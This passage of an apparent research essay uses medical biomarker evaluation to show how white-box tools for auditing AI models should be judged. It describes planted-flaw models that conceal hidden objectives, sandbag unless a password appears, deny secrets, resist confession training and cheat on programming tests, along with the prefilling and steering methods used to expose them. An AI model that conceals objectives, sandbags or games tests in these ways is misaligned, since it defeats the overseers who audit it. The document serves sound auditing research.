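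Van Calster and colleagues also reject the partial AUC, which Pepe, Janes and their co-authors had preferred for screening. They argue that nobody can say whether one error rate is tolerable without knowing the prevalence and the other error rate. This is a good reason to prefer net benefit when someone can state a threshold. But a fixed false positive rate still makes sense for a monitor whose human reviewers can handle only so many alerts a day.

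### Choosing the thresholds

For audits, the threshold may be harder to obtain than the data. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg argue that a threshold is necessary anyway. If a test gives a 40% risk and nobody knows whether that is high or low, the result cannot guide a decision, and there is no point in evaluating how well it would guide one.

An evaluator needs only a reasonable range of risk thresholds, which must be based on the harms involved and not on where the tool looks best on the curve. In a 2016 paper, an imagined urologist chooses 5% to 20% for prostate biopsy. The lower limit is 5% because about 5% of 70-year-old men have aggressive cancer and doctors don't biopsy all of them, and because biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men. The upper limit is 20% because few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were higher.

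Existing practice can set similar limits for audits. In the 1,000-model example, a developer that releases every model cleared by behavioural testing accepts a 4.7% risk that each one has a hidden objective. The developer's threshold must be above 4.7%, unless the policy contradicts the developer's own view of the harms. A government might well choose a lower threshold for the same model, because it doesn't bear the losses from a delayed release.

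The threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. A day of extra testing justifies a much lower threshold than cancelling a release. If investigators could confirm and fix only half of the real hidden objectives they looked into, the benefit B would halve and a threshold of 10% would rise to 18%. In the example, adding internals no longer has an advantage at that threshold.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests averaging performance over only the relevant thresholds. Across thresholds from 5% to 20%, adding internals raises the average net benefit by 0.003. An average makes it easy to compare many tools, but it hides that this one does harm at thresholds above 18%, so evaluators should also publish the net-benefit curve.

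### Does the gain have to be statistically significant?

Statisticians disagree about whether a gain in net benefit should pass a significance test. In another paper called *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that it should not. Someone who has to catch one of two buses should take the one more likely to arrive on time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because they can't wait for more data.

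They also show how large a sample such tests would need. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.76 had a net benefit of 0.167 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.157 for biopsying every man. The gain is equivalent to sparing 9 men in 100 a biopsy without missing any cancers, but its p-value was 0.058. Researchers would need about 12,000 men to test the gain reliably at a threshold of 7.5%, and even 250,000 would be too few at 5%. Comparing two models could require millions of men.

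Vickers and his co-authors were partly responding to a 2019 editorial by Kathleen Kerr and others. They say Kerr's group argued that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, and that confidence intervals matter more when the current policy is to treat no one. Because of this debate, Van Calster and colleagues leave the question open, asking for confidence intervals on other measures but making an exception for clinical utility.

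The argument against significance tests is convincing when an auditor already has access and must give a verdict before release. It is weaker when a researcher claims that a tool improves audits, because the researcher can wait for more data. Vickers and his co-authors accept that uncertainty can justify further research, and suggest reporting the probability that a strategy is the best available.

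For the 1,000 models, if internals changed as few verdicts as the totals allow, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.005 runs from about −0.001 to 0.011. With no other evidence about the tool, the probability that it helps at a threshold of 10% is roughly 94%. With 100 models and the same rates, the probability falls to about two in three. This lower probability might be enough for an auditor to use a tool that costs almost nothing, but it would be weak support for a rule requiring developers to give auditors access to their models' weights.

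## What happened to medical markers that were judged too early?

Many medical markers looked valuable in their first studies but added little when researchers tested them in larger or better-designed ones. In several cases, later researchers also found the mistake behind the first result. People who evaluate white-box tools could easily make most of the same mistakes.

### Ten markers and the usual risk factors

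Since 1948, the Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town, and later their children, to learn what leads to heart disease. Doctors use the Framingham risk score, a formula derived from the study, to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease based on age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. By the early 2000s, researchers had linked many other substances in blood and urine to heart disease. They hoped measuring several at once would improve these predictions.

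In *Multiple Biomarkers for the Prediction of First Major Cardiovascular Events and Death*, Wang, Gona and colleagues (2006) tested ten markers that earlier studies had associated with death or heart disease. The markers included BNP and C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. The study followed 3,209 participants in the Framingham study for a median of 7.4 years, during which 207 died. The researchers combined the five markers that best predicted death into one score. After adjustment for the usual risk factors, people in the top fifth of scores died at about four times the rate of people in the bottom two fifths.

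A similar score for major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, used two markers. The next table gives a version of the AUC that accounts for the timing of events.

| Information used | Death | First major cardiovascular event |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Age, sex and marker score | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Age, sex and the usual risk factors | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| All of these | 0.82 | 0.77 |

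The gain depends on the baseline. For both outcomes, the marker score adds twice as much to a prediction based only on age and sex as to one that also includes the usual risk factors. A study that used only age and sex as its baseline could have reported a gain of 0.04 for death, but doctors would have gained 0.02, because they already measure blood pressure and cholesterol.

A fourfold difference in death rates can produce such a small gain partly because it compares only the highest and lowest groups. The middle two fifths died at only 1.34 times the rate of the bottom two fifths. If the three groups had been alike in every other way, just under half of the deaths would have been in the top fifth, and a doctor who flagged only that group would have missed the rest.

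Even the rise of 0.02 is probably an overestimate, because Wang and his co-authors chose the markers, set their weights and calculated the AUC on the same participants.

Routine measurements are also hard to beat in other groups. *Comparison of non-traditional biomarkers, and combinations of biomarkers, for vascular risk prediction* reports that conventional risk factors predicted cardiovascular events in people with type 2 diabetes with an AUC of 0.722. Without those factors, five newer markers combined reached only 0.642.

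### C-reactive protein

CRP attracted more attention than most of these markers. In *C-reactive protein and other markers of inflammation* (2000), a study of women, it was the strongest single predictor of cardiovascular events among 12 markers. Women in the top quarter of CRP levels had 4.4 times the risk of women in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 2.2 to 8.9). Two years later, a study led by Paul Ridker reported on 27,939 women followed for eight years. It found that CRP predicted events better than LDL ("bad") cholesterol, according to the Gray Sheet's *Heart health marker*.

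Outperforming LDL cholesterol is a weak standard for a new test, because doctors don't estimate risk from LDL alone. The 2002 study also found that CRP predicted events after adjustment for the Framingham score, but this association doesn't show how much, if at all, adding CRP improves prediction.

Professional bodies disagreed about CRP testing. In 2003 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Heart Association left it to the doctor's discretion. In 2007 the European Society of Cardiology called it "premature" to include CRP in standard risk models, but in 2009 the Canadian Cardiovascular Society recommended testing for patients at intermediate risk.

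*C-Reactive Protein, Fibrinogen, and Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2012) then pooled individual records from 52 studies. The records included CRP levels for 166,596 people without previous cardiovascular disease, 13,568 of whom later had a first heart attack or stroke. Adding CRP to the usual risk factors raised the AUC by 0.0039. This increase was tiny, but it was highly significant (p < 0.001) because the sample was so large.

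The association was also weaker than in the first study. After adjustment, each standard deviation increase in CRP was associated with a 20% higher rate of events. If CRP levels follow a normal curve on a log scale, the rate in the top quarter would be about 1.6 times that in the bottom quarter, compared with 4.4 times in the study of women. Part of the difference arises because the 4.4 was not adjusted for other risk factors, but a doctor who already knows those factors needs the adjusted figure.

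CRP also improved prediction in men but not in women, although the early claims came from studies of women. The collaboration could not explain this difference by smoking or hormone treatment, though its data on hormone treatment were incomplete.

HDL cholesterol, which doctors routinely measure, raised the AUC by only 0.0050 when the researchers added it to the other factors, so these results don't make CRP worthless. Whether to measure CRP therefore depends on what doctors would do with the result.

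*Classical and Novel Biomarkers for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in the United States* explains that a new marker is most useful for people at intermediate risk. People at high risk need treatment whatever the marker shows, and people at low risk may need none even if it is raised. The collaboration therefore modelled a policy of testing only where the result could change treatment:

1. Among 100,000 adults aged 40 or over, the usual risk factors put 15,025 at intermediate risk, meaning a 10% to 20% chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years.
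2. About 1,800 of these already qualify for statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, for other reasons such as diabetes. Doctors measure CRP in the remaining 13,199.
3. People whose estimated risk then reaches 20% start taking statins, which the researchers assumed would prevent a fifth of their events.
4. The policy prevents about 30 events over ten years, or one for every 440 people tested.

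One event per 440 people might be enough to justify a cheap blood test, but a tool that needs access to a model's weights and several days of expert time would be much harder to justify with a similar yield.

### Why early claims are too large

CRP was one of many markers that researchers claimed would improve on established formulas. Tzoulaki, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis (2009), in *Assessment of Claims of Improved Prediction Beyond the Framingham Risk Score*, examined 79 articles that tested markers added to the Framingham score. They concluded that most had flaws in design, analysis or reporting that cast doubt on the claimed improvements.

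*Biobanking in Atherosclerotic Disease, Opportunities and Pitfalls*, a 2011 review, similarly found that panels of several markers had produced small gains or none. It notes an exception, a 2008 study in which Zethelius and colleagues added four markers to established risk factors in 1,135 Swedish men. The AUC for cardiovascular death rose from 0.664 to 0.766, far more than in the Framingham study. But the men were all about 71 when the study began, so age, usually the strongest predictor, could contribute almost nothing to the baseline AUC. The gain may well be real for men of that age, but it would probably be much smaller in a mixed-age population.

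Other gains shrink when researchers test a formula on new patients. Tripathy and Patel describe a formula for patients treated for blocked heart arteries, which combined two blood measurements with diabetes and high blood pressure. Its AUC was 0.768 in the data used to build it and 0.633 in other patients. Many markers are never tested this way. Of the 42 markers in Tripathy and Patel's review, 38 appeared in only one of the included studies.

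Selective attention adds to the problem. Suppose a marker raises risk by 20%, and many small studies estimate this with a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. About one study in seven will find a statistically significant increase, and the average increase in those studies will be about 64%. If journals and readers prefer significant results, the marker will therefore seem to raise risk more than it does, even if every researcher is honest.

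In *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers Reported in Highly Cited Individual Articles and in Subsequent Meta-analyses*, Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011) took 35 associations between a marker and a disease, each from a highly cited article, and compared the article's estimate with later evidence. In 29 cases, the pooled estimate from all studies was smaller than the article's. Only 15 of the 35 associations were statistically significant in the largest study of each, and 7 of those 15 showed an increase in risk of more than 37%.

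Research on white-box tools is prone to the same pattern. A team can try many tools, layers and model organisms, and one striking success will attract more attention than several failures. The gain reported in the first paper about a tool is therefore likely to be an overestimate, even if the team made no mistakes.

### A protein pattern for ovarian cancer

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when treatment is less effective, so an early blood test would be valuable. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) reported one in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*. They used a mass spectrometer, which sorts the molecules in a drop of blood serum by mass and graphs them as thousands of peaks. A computer program searched these graphs for a combination of peaks that separated 50 women with ovarian cancer from 50 without it.

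The researchers then tried the pattern on 116 new samples. It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and wrongly flagged only 3 of the 66 women without cancer. The researchers reported that 94% of positive results were correct.

That last figure could not apply to screening, because 43% of the samples came from women with cancer. If one woman in 2,500 has ovarian cancer, a test with the same error rates would flag more than 100 healthy women for each cancer it found.

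Other scientists found a more basic problem when they examined the data, which the team had put online. *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) compared three of the team's ovarian cancer experiments. Peaks that separated cancer from normal samples in one experiment did not do so in the others. In one experiment, the equipment or procedure seemed to have changed partway through. In another, the statisticians could tell cancer from normal samples using parts of the graph that contained only noise.

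Noise cannot carry information about cancer, so the program had probably learnt to detect a difference in how the laboratory processed the two kinds of sample, for example on different days. Scientists call this a batch effect. Testing on held-out samples from the same experiment does not reveal the problem, because those samples have the same difference. Laboratories can prevent it by processing the samples in random order.

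Makers of model organisms face a similar problem. If they fine-tune every flawed model and leave the sound ones untouched, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting signs of fine-tuning. They should therefore put the sound models through the same training steps on harmless data. Evaluators could also borrow the statisticians' check by testing whether the probe still separates the groups on inputs, or in parts of the model, that should be unrelated to the flaw.

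### Panels tested before diagnosis

Other teams looked for small panels of known proteins that they hoped would improve on CA-125, the established blood marker for ovarian cancer. They developed these panels mostly on blood from women already diagnosed with the disease. A screening test has to work earlier, when a tumour is smaller and may release less of each protein.

Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues (2011) could test the panels under these conditions in *A Framework for Evaluating Biomarkers for Early Detection* because a large screening trial had stored its participants' blood. They compared samples from 118 women who had given blood before an ovarian cancer diagnosis with samples from 951 women who did not develop the disease. The laboratories that measured the 28 proteins did not know which group each sample came from.

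The researchers evaluated five panels of six to eight markers each, following a plan fixed in advance. Among women diagnosed within a year of giving blood, one panel did about as well as CA-125 alone and the other four did worse. The researchers also used the stored samples to build a new model from all 28 markers, but it did not improve on CA-125 either.

The panels may have been accurate for the women in the original studies. Doctors had already found those women's cancers by other means, so the studies showed little about how much a panel would add for anyone else. The stored samples made a fair test possible because the trial had collected them before anyone knew who would develop cancer.

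### Gene signatures that reached patients

The protein pattern never became a routine test, but researchers at Duke University used a flawed marker to choose patients' treatment. *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (Potti, Dressman and colleagues, 2006) reported that patterns of gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. From 2007, Duke ran clinical trials that used these "signatures" to help choose patients' drugs.

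In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009), Baggerly and Coombes described their attempt to reproduce the results from the published data. Several gene lists were off by one row, so the named genes were not the ones the software had used. In some datasets, the labels for drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells were reversed. A test with reversed labels could steer patients towards the drug least likely to help them.

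Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after an outside review, and stopped them for good in 2010. Journals retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct.

The US Institute of Medicine reviewed the case in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). It recommended that, before anyone uses a test to direct treatment, researchers fix every step of the test's computation before evaluating it, confirm the test on independent samples, and make the data and code available.

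The report's advice suits white-box tools because they also depend on long chains of computation that few people check. An evaluator could read activations from the wrong layer or subtract a steering direction that should have been added. The results might still look plausible, particularly if the evaluator keeps adjusting other settings until the tool seems to work.

### Coronary calcium, a marker that lasted

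Calcium builds up in the walls of diseased heart arteries, and doctors can measure it with a CT scan. The evidence that this measurement improves predictions is much better than the evidence for most blood markers.

Kerr and colleagues used a study of calcium in 5,878 people to criticise the NRI. Polonsky and colleagues had analysed the same people in 2010 and found that adding calcium to the usual risk factors raised the AUC for coronary heart disease from 0.76 to 0.81. This reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by about a fifth.

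Calcium scores also improve decisions. At a threshold of 10%, the roughly 150 extra false alarms in Kerr and colleagues' data cancel out 17 of the 40 or so extra detections. That leaves a net gain of 23 detections, or one for roughly every 250 people scanned. The weighted NRI was slightly negative despite this gain because it counts a missed case as no worse than a false alarm.

Yeboah and colleagues (2012) compared calcium with five other markers in 1,330 people from the same study, all at intermediate risk. Adding calcium raised the AUC from 0.623 to 0.784, while adding CRP raised it only to 0.640. The baseline is weak because the people were selected for having similar risk scores, so those scores can't rank them well. The comparison between markers is still fair, because each was added to the same baseline in the same people.

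A later Danish study, *Coronary artery calcification score and 19 biomarkers on cardiovascular events*, followed 1,211 middle-aged men and women chosen at random from the population. Over ten years, 92 of them had a cardiovascular event. After adjustment for other risk factors, people with the highest calcium scores had about five times the event rate of people without calcium. People in the top quarter of CRP levels had 2.3 times the rate. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 92 events, but they are in the same direction as those from the earlier studies.

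This evidence had several strengths that the evidence for the failed markers lacked. The researchers scanned ordinary people before they fell ill, compared calcium with a full set of established risk factors, and repeated the result in other populations. A high score could also change treatment, since doctors can prescribe statins to someone whose risk had looked borderline.

Calcium in an artery is part of the disease, whereas CRP rises with many kinds of inflammation, and this difference probably also gives calcium an advantage as a marker. The gradient methods in *Pando* had a similar advantage over the SAE, since their scores tracked the model's decision more closely.

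Even for calcium, it is less certain that testing saves lives. The Danish trial DANCAVAS, published in 2022, invited men aged 65 to 74 to heart and artery tests that included a calcium scan. After a median of more than five years, 12.6% of the invited men had died, compared with 13.1% of those not invited. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial could not separate the effect of the scan from that of the other tests.

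### An accurate cancer test and its trial

The Galleri test, made by the US company GRAIL, looks in a blood sample for DNA fragments with chemical patterns typical of cancer and predicts where in the body the cancer is. GRAIL developed it on samples from people known to have cancer and people without it. According to *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*, the test had an FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 51.5% in that research. The TPR was 16.8% for cancers at stage I, when they are small and have not spread, and 90.1% at stage IV, when they have reached distant organs. The overall TPR therefore depended heavily on the share of advanced cancers in the samples.

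A later study, PATHFINDER, tried the test on 6,662 people in US clinics. *The Terminator* reports that only 35 of the 92 people with positive results had cancer.

The NHS-Galleri trial then tested whether annual screening with Galleri improves on usual care in England. The researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 78 and randomly assigned them to two groups. They tested one group's blood with Galleri and sent anyone with a positive result for further investigation. They stored the other group's blood without testing it. Both groups could still attend the usual screening programmes.

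*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate the test was over three annual rounds. The false positive rate was 0.45%, as low as in the early research, and 52% of positive results were correct. When the test found a cancer, its first prediction of the location was right 87% of the time. The true positive rate was 30.7%, lower than in the early research, and two thirds of the cancers the test missed were at stage I or II. The true positive rate ranged from 89% for cancers of the liver and bile ducts to 2.5% for melanoma.

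A positive result was therefore fairly reliable. But the trial's main aim was to reduce the number of cancers that doctors first find at stage III or IV. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 12 types of cancer that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths.

| Stage at diagnosis | Blood tested (71,122 people) | Blood stored (71,128 people) |
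|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers than the control group, but a larger increase in stage III cancers outweighed that reduction. In the main analysis, which counts people with several cancers slightly differently, 706 people in the tested group had late-stage cancer, compared with 688 in the control group. The rate was 1.03 times as high in the tested group (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). GRAIL had planned the trial around a reduction of about 20%, which is well outside that interval.

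Galleri found cancer in 937 people, but about three quarters of them would probably have been diagnosed during the trial anyway. Randomisation made it possible to estimate this by comparing the tested and untested groups. In the tested group, doctors found 646 fewer cancers in other ways, mostly through symptoms, and existing screening programmes found 54 fewer, which leaves 237 additional diagnoses. The accuracy results alone would have suggested a much larger benefit, because screening of all kinds found 32.3% of cancers in the tested group and 8.5% in the untested group, a nearly fourfold difference.

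Those people may still have benefited from an earlier diagnosis. The rate of stage III and IV cancer was 19% higher in the tested group in the first round, then 5% lower in the second and 12% lower in the third. The first round may have uncovered a backlog of cancers that had not yet caused symptoms, though none of the three differences was statistically significant. The combined measure also does not capture any benefit from finding a cancer at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. But some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Sasieni and colleagues say longer follow-up is needed to settle this, and they have yet to report on deaths from cancer.

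The headline of the NHS-Galleri trial's announcement featured a secondary result, "fewer diagnoses of the most advanced cancers", although the opening sentence added that late-stage cancers had not fallen overall. Under the trial's analysis plan, formal testing stopped when the main result was not significant, so this stage IV result can only suggest a benefit. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the trial judged the test not ready for population-wide screening.

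A white-box tool could disappoint in the same way. Its flags might nearly always be correct, but the tool would prevent little harm if ordinary monitoring would have exposed the same hidden objectives soon after release, before they did much damage. To find this out, an evaluator has to compare models audited with the tool to similar models audited without it, because checking the flags shows only whether they are correct.

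### The errors and their equivalents in audits

| Error | Medical case | Equivalent in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | Wang and colleagues' marker score adds 0.04 to age and sex for predicting death, but 0.02 once the usual risk factors are included | Comparing a probe with a few direct questions instead of a skilled investigator |
| Extreme cases | Panels developed on women with diagnosed ovarian cancer did no better than CA-125 in blood taken earlier | Testing a tool only on models trained to show a flaw strongly |
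| Data reuse | A heart formula's AUC fell from 0.768 to 0.633 in new patients | Choosing the best SAE feature and scoring it on the same models |
| Batch effects | Noise in the measurements separated ovarian cancer samples from normal ones | Fine-tuning the flawed models but not the sound ones |
| Unchecked data and code | Duke's gene lists were off by one row and some labels were reversed | Reading the wrong layer, or steering in the wrong direction |
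| Selective reporting | For 29 of 35 highly cited associations, later pooled estimates were smaller | Publishing the one audit in which the tool found the flaw |
| No decision attached | CRP cannot change treatment for people who already qualify for statins | Examining the activations of a model that the developer will release whatever the result |

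## What have audits of whole models found?

Since 2025, several groups have tested auditing tools on models with planted flaws. Some report that white-box tools helped the auditors, while others report that better prompting helped more. Much of the disagreement comes from what else the auditors could use. In some studies, auditors with access to internals could also search the training data. In another, the behavioural baseline was a single exchange with the model.

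### Internals and training data together

Much of this research builds on an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the same target, researchers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models were said to share, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the target to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

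Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the target and three found the objective. Those three had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth had neither. A team could have found the invented documents just by searching the data, so it is unclear from the game how much the internals contributed. The result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, it would be the restricted team a quarter of the time.

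In July 2025, Anthropic reported on investigator agents that played the same game. The agents could chat with the target, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The number of runs matters when comparing tools, because four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time without any new tool.

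Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an SAE let the agents succeed only if its training data included the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data, in which case an auditor allowed to search that data might have gained little from the activations.

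The same project included an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person then had to review many possibly concerning transcripts. An auditor who can run enough conversations can therefore find a lot through conversation alone.

### Where prompting worked and where it failed

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared behavioural and white-box methods without giving the auditor any training data. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

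- One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits.
- The third answers as if the user is a woman, or in another version a man.

A small language model acted as the auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for and one exchange with the audited model, and had to guess the secret. In the harder condition, the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret, and the audited model usually refused to answer.

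Two behavioural methods worked best here. One prefilled the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", and the other had the model write the user's next message. Both revealed the Base64 instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also did better than reading the exchange alone, but not as well as the behavioural methods. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret is often missing from the activations during a refusal.

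White-box tools helped more consistently on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to answer. To check this, the researchers ran the same tools on the original model, which had not learnt the secret. The tools' output then made no difference or misled the auditor, except with Base64, some of which the original model could already decode. The trained models' activations therefore contained relevant information.

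The study doesn't show whether that information adds anything to good behavioural testing. The researchers compared the white-box tools with a single exchange, and they acknowledge that a capable auditor might uncover the secrets in a longer conversation. They also didn't report what an auditor could do with a prefilled reply and the output of the logit lens or an SAE together. For two of the three secrets, any other tool could have improved on a prefilled reply by less than 10 percentage points.

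The secret word was harder to elicit. Almost every method failed when the auditor asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Results improved notably when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language. Combining prefilling with fuzzing, a white-box method that adds random noise to the activations, also improved results. White-box access therefore improved on prefilling alone, although changing the prompt did too.

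Behavioural testing did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues. One team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of ability, unless the prompt contained a password. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The team also made benign models to try to provoke false alarms. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditors could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone.

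An auditor without the password sees only low scores, which could equally come from a model that lacks the ability. The game was harder than some real audits would be, because the sandbagging models didn't need to reason in writing about when to underperform. The researchers call this assumption probably over-conservative for today's systems. The failure of behavioural testing doesn't show that white-box access does better. To show that, a white-box method would have to separate the sandbagging models from the benign ones.

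### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare many tools on a larger and more varied set of models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

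The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained "demonstration" models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and "document" models on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, when asked, document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and demonstration models on 9%.

The researchers therefore trained the models against confessing, again in two ways. The milder version trains a model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. The stronger version, which uses a method called KTO, also trains it on confessions marked as bad answers. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

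The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also gets one extra tool. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges any of the ten to be correct. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

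| Tool added to chat | Needs internals | Success on all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages, or plain text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded writing of the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
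| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

With a scaffolded tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent gets all the results at once. Prefilling raised success by 16 points with this scaffolding and not at all without it. The agent could prefill in both cases, so the gain came from using prefilling better.

The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on the training:

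| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four groups, white-box tools changed the success rate by less than half a point, but this average includes steering towards honesty, which lowered success by 13 points. The other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone, and about 11 points above it on document models with the milder training. Activation oracles and steering based on prefilled confessions did best, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any group.

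Even on those models, the white-box tools did much worse than scaffolded text completion, which reached 86.6%. Plain text completion suits models trained on documents because they can write similar documents. On demonstration models trained with KTO, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent do worse. White-box tools therefore did not help on the models where behavioural testing left the most room for improvement.

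The comparison may understate what white-box tools can do, because the agent could only use the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If a model behaves oddly only when a user mentions Anthropic, its activations on a general question may not reveal this. With the scaffolded tools, the agent could suggest a topic and request another batch. A fairer test would let the agent direct both kinds of tool.

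### The case of AI regulation

One of the 14 behaviours is expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the document model with the milder training, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

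The SAE's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Compared with chat, it raised success from 6% to 50%, a gain of 7 runs out of 16. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and the activation oracle in 14. An evaluator who replaced scaffolded prefilling with the SAE would therefore report a loss of 7 runs.

The behaviour in this case was also one of six that the researchers used to develop their tools, in the same version of the model. They chose settings such as steering strength and the SAE feature filter by testing them on models with behaviours from that group, so some of the SAE's success may come from tuning.

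By contrast, no white-box tool helped the agent find the behaviour involving Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages in bulk, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration model.

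### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's outputs pointed towards it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. A judge that knows the answer can recognise a clue that an investigator would miss. The gap resembles the difference between association and incremental value.

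Agents often made little use of a helpful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. On document models, scaffolded text completion reliably revealed behaviours that agents without scaffolding found in only about 15% of runs. When agents used prefilling, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agents. A model steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They missed behaviours that agents usually found with chat alone. Agents identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the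 summaries.

Agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model had learnt to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE listed features for competitive programming, the right subject, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which the agent mistook for flattery.

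The gap also affects behavioural tools such as text completion and Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues think scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A better agent would probably use an SAE more effectively, but it would also ask better questions in chat, so it is hard to predict whether the gain from access to internals would rise or fall.

### How certain are the AuditBench figures?

The 16 runs on each model are not independent tests, and neither are the four models with each behaviour, so the study's effective sample size is closer to 14, the number of behaviours.

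The average white-box gain of 6.7 points comes from 14 models. If the true gain varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 18 points, so the average gain could easily be zero. That much variation seems plausible, since the activation oracle raised success by 81 points on the model opposed to AI regulation. The advantage of scaffolded text completion over chat is more certain. Its overall gain was 22.5 points, and even a standard deviation of 30 would give an interval of about 5 to 40.

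The two best white-box tools each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the document models with milder training. If a tool and chat were equally good and never tied, the tool would win on 8 or more behaviours about 40% of the time.

AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent makes ten guesses, and even a successful run can include nine wrong ones. A developer who received ten guesses about a real model would have to investigate each one, and might find that all of them were wrong. Net benefit can't be calculated from the success rates alone, because the calculation also needs a false positive rate.

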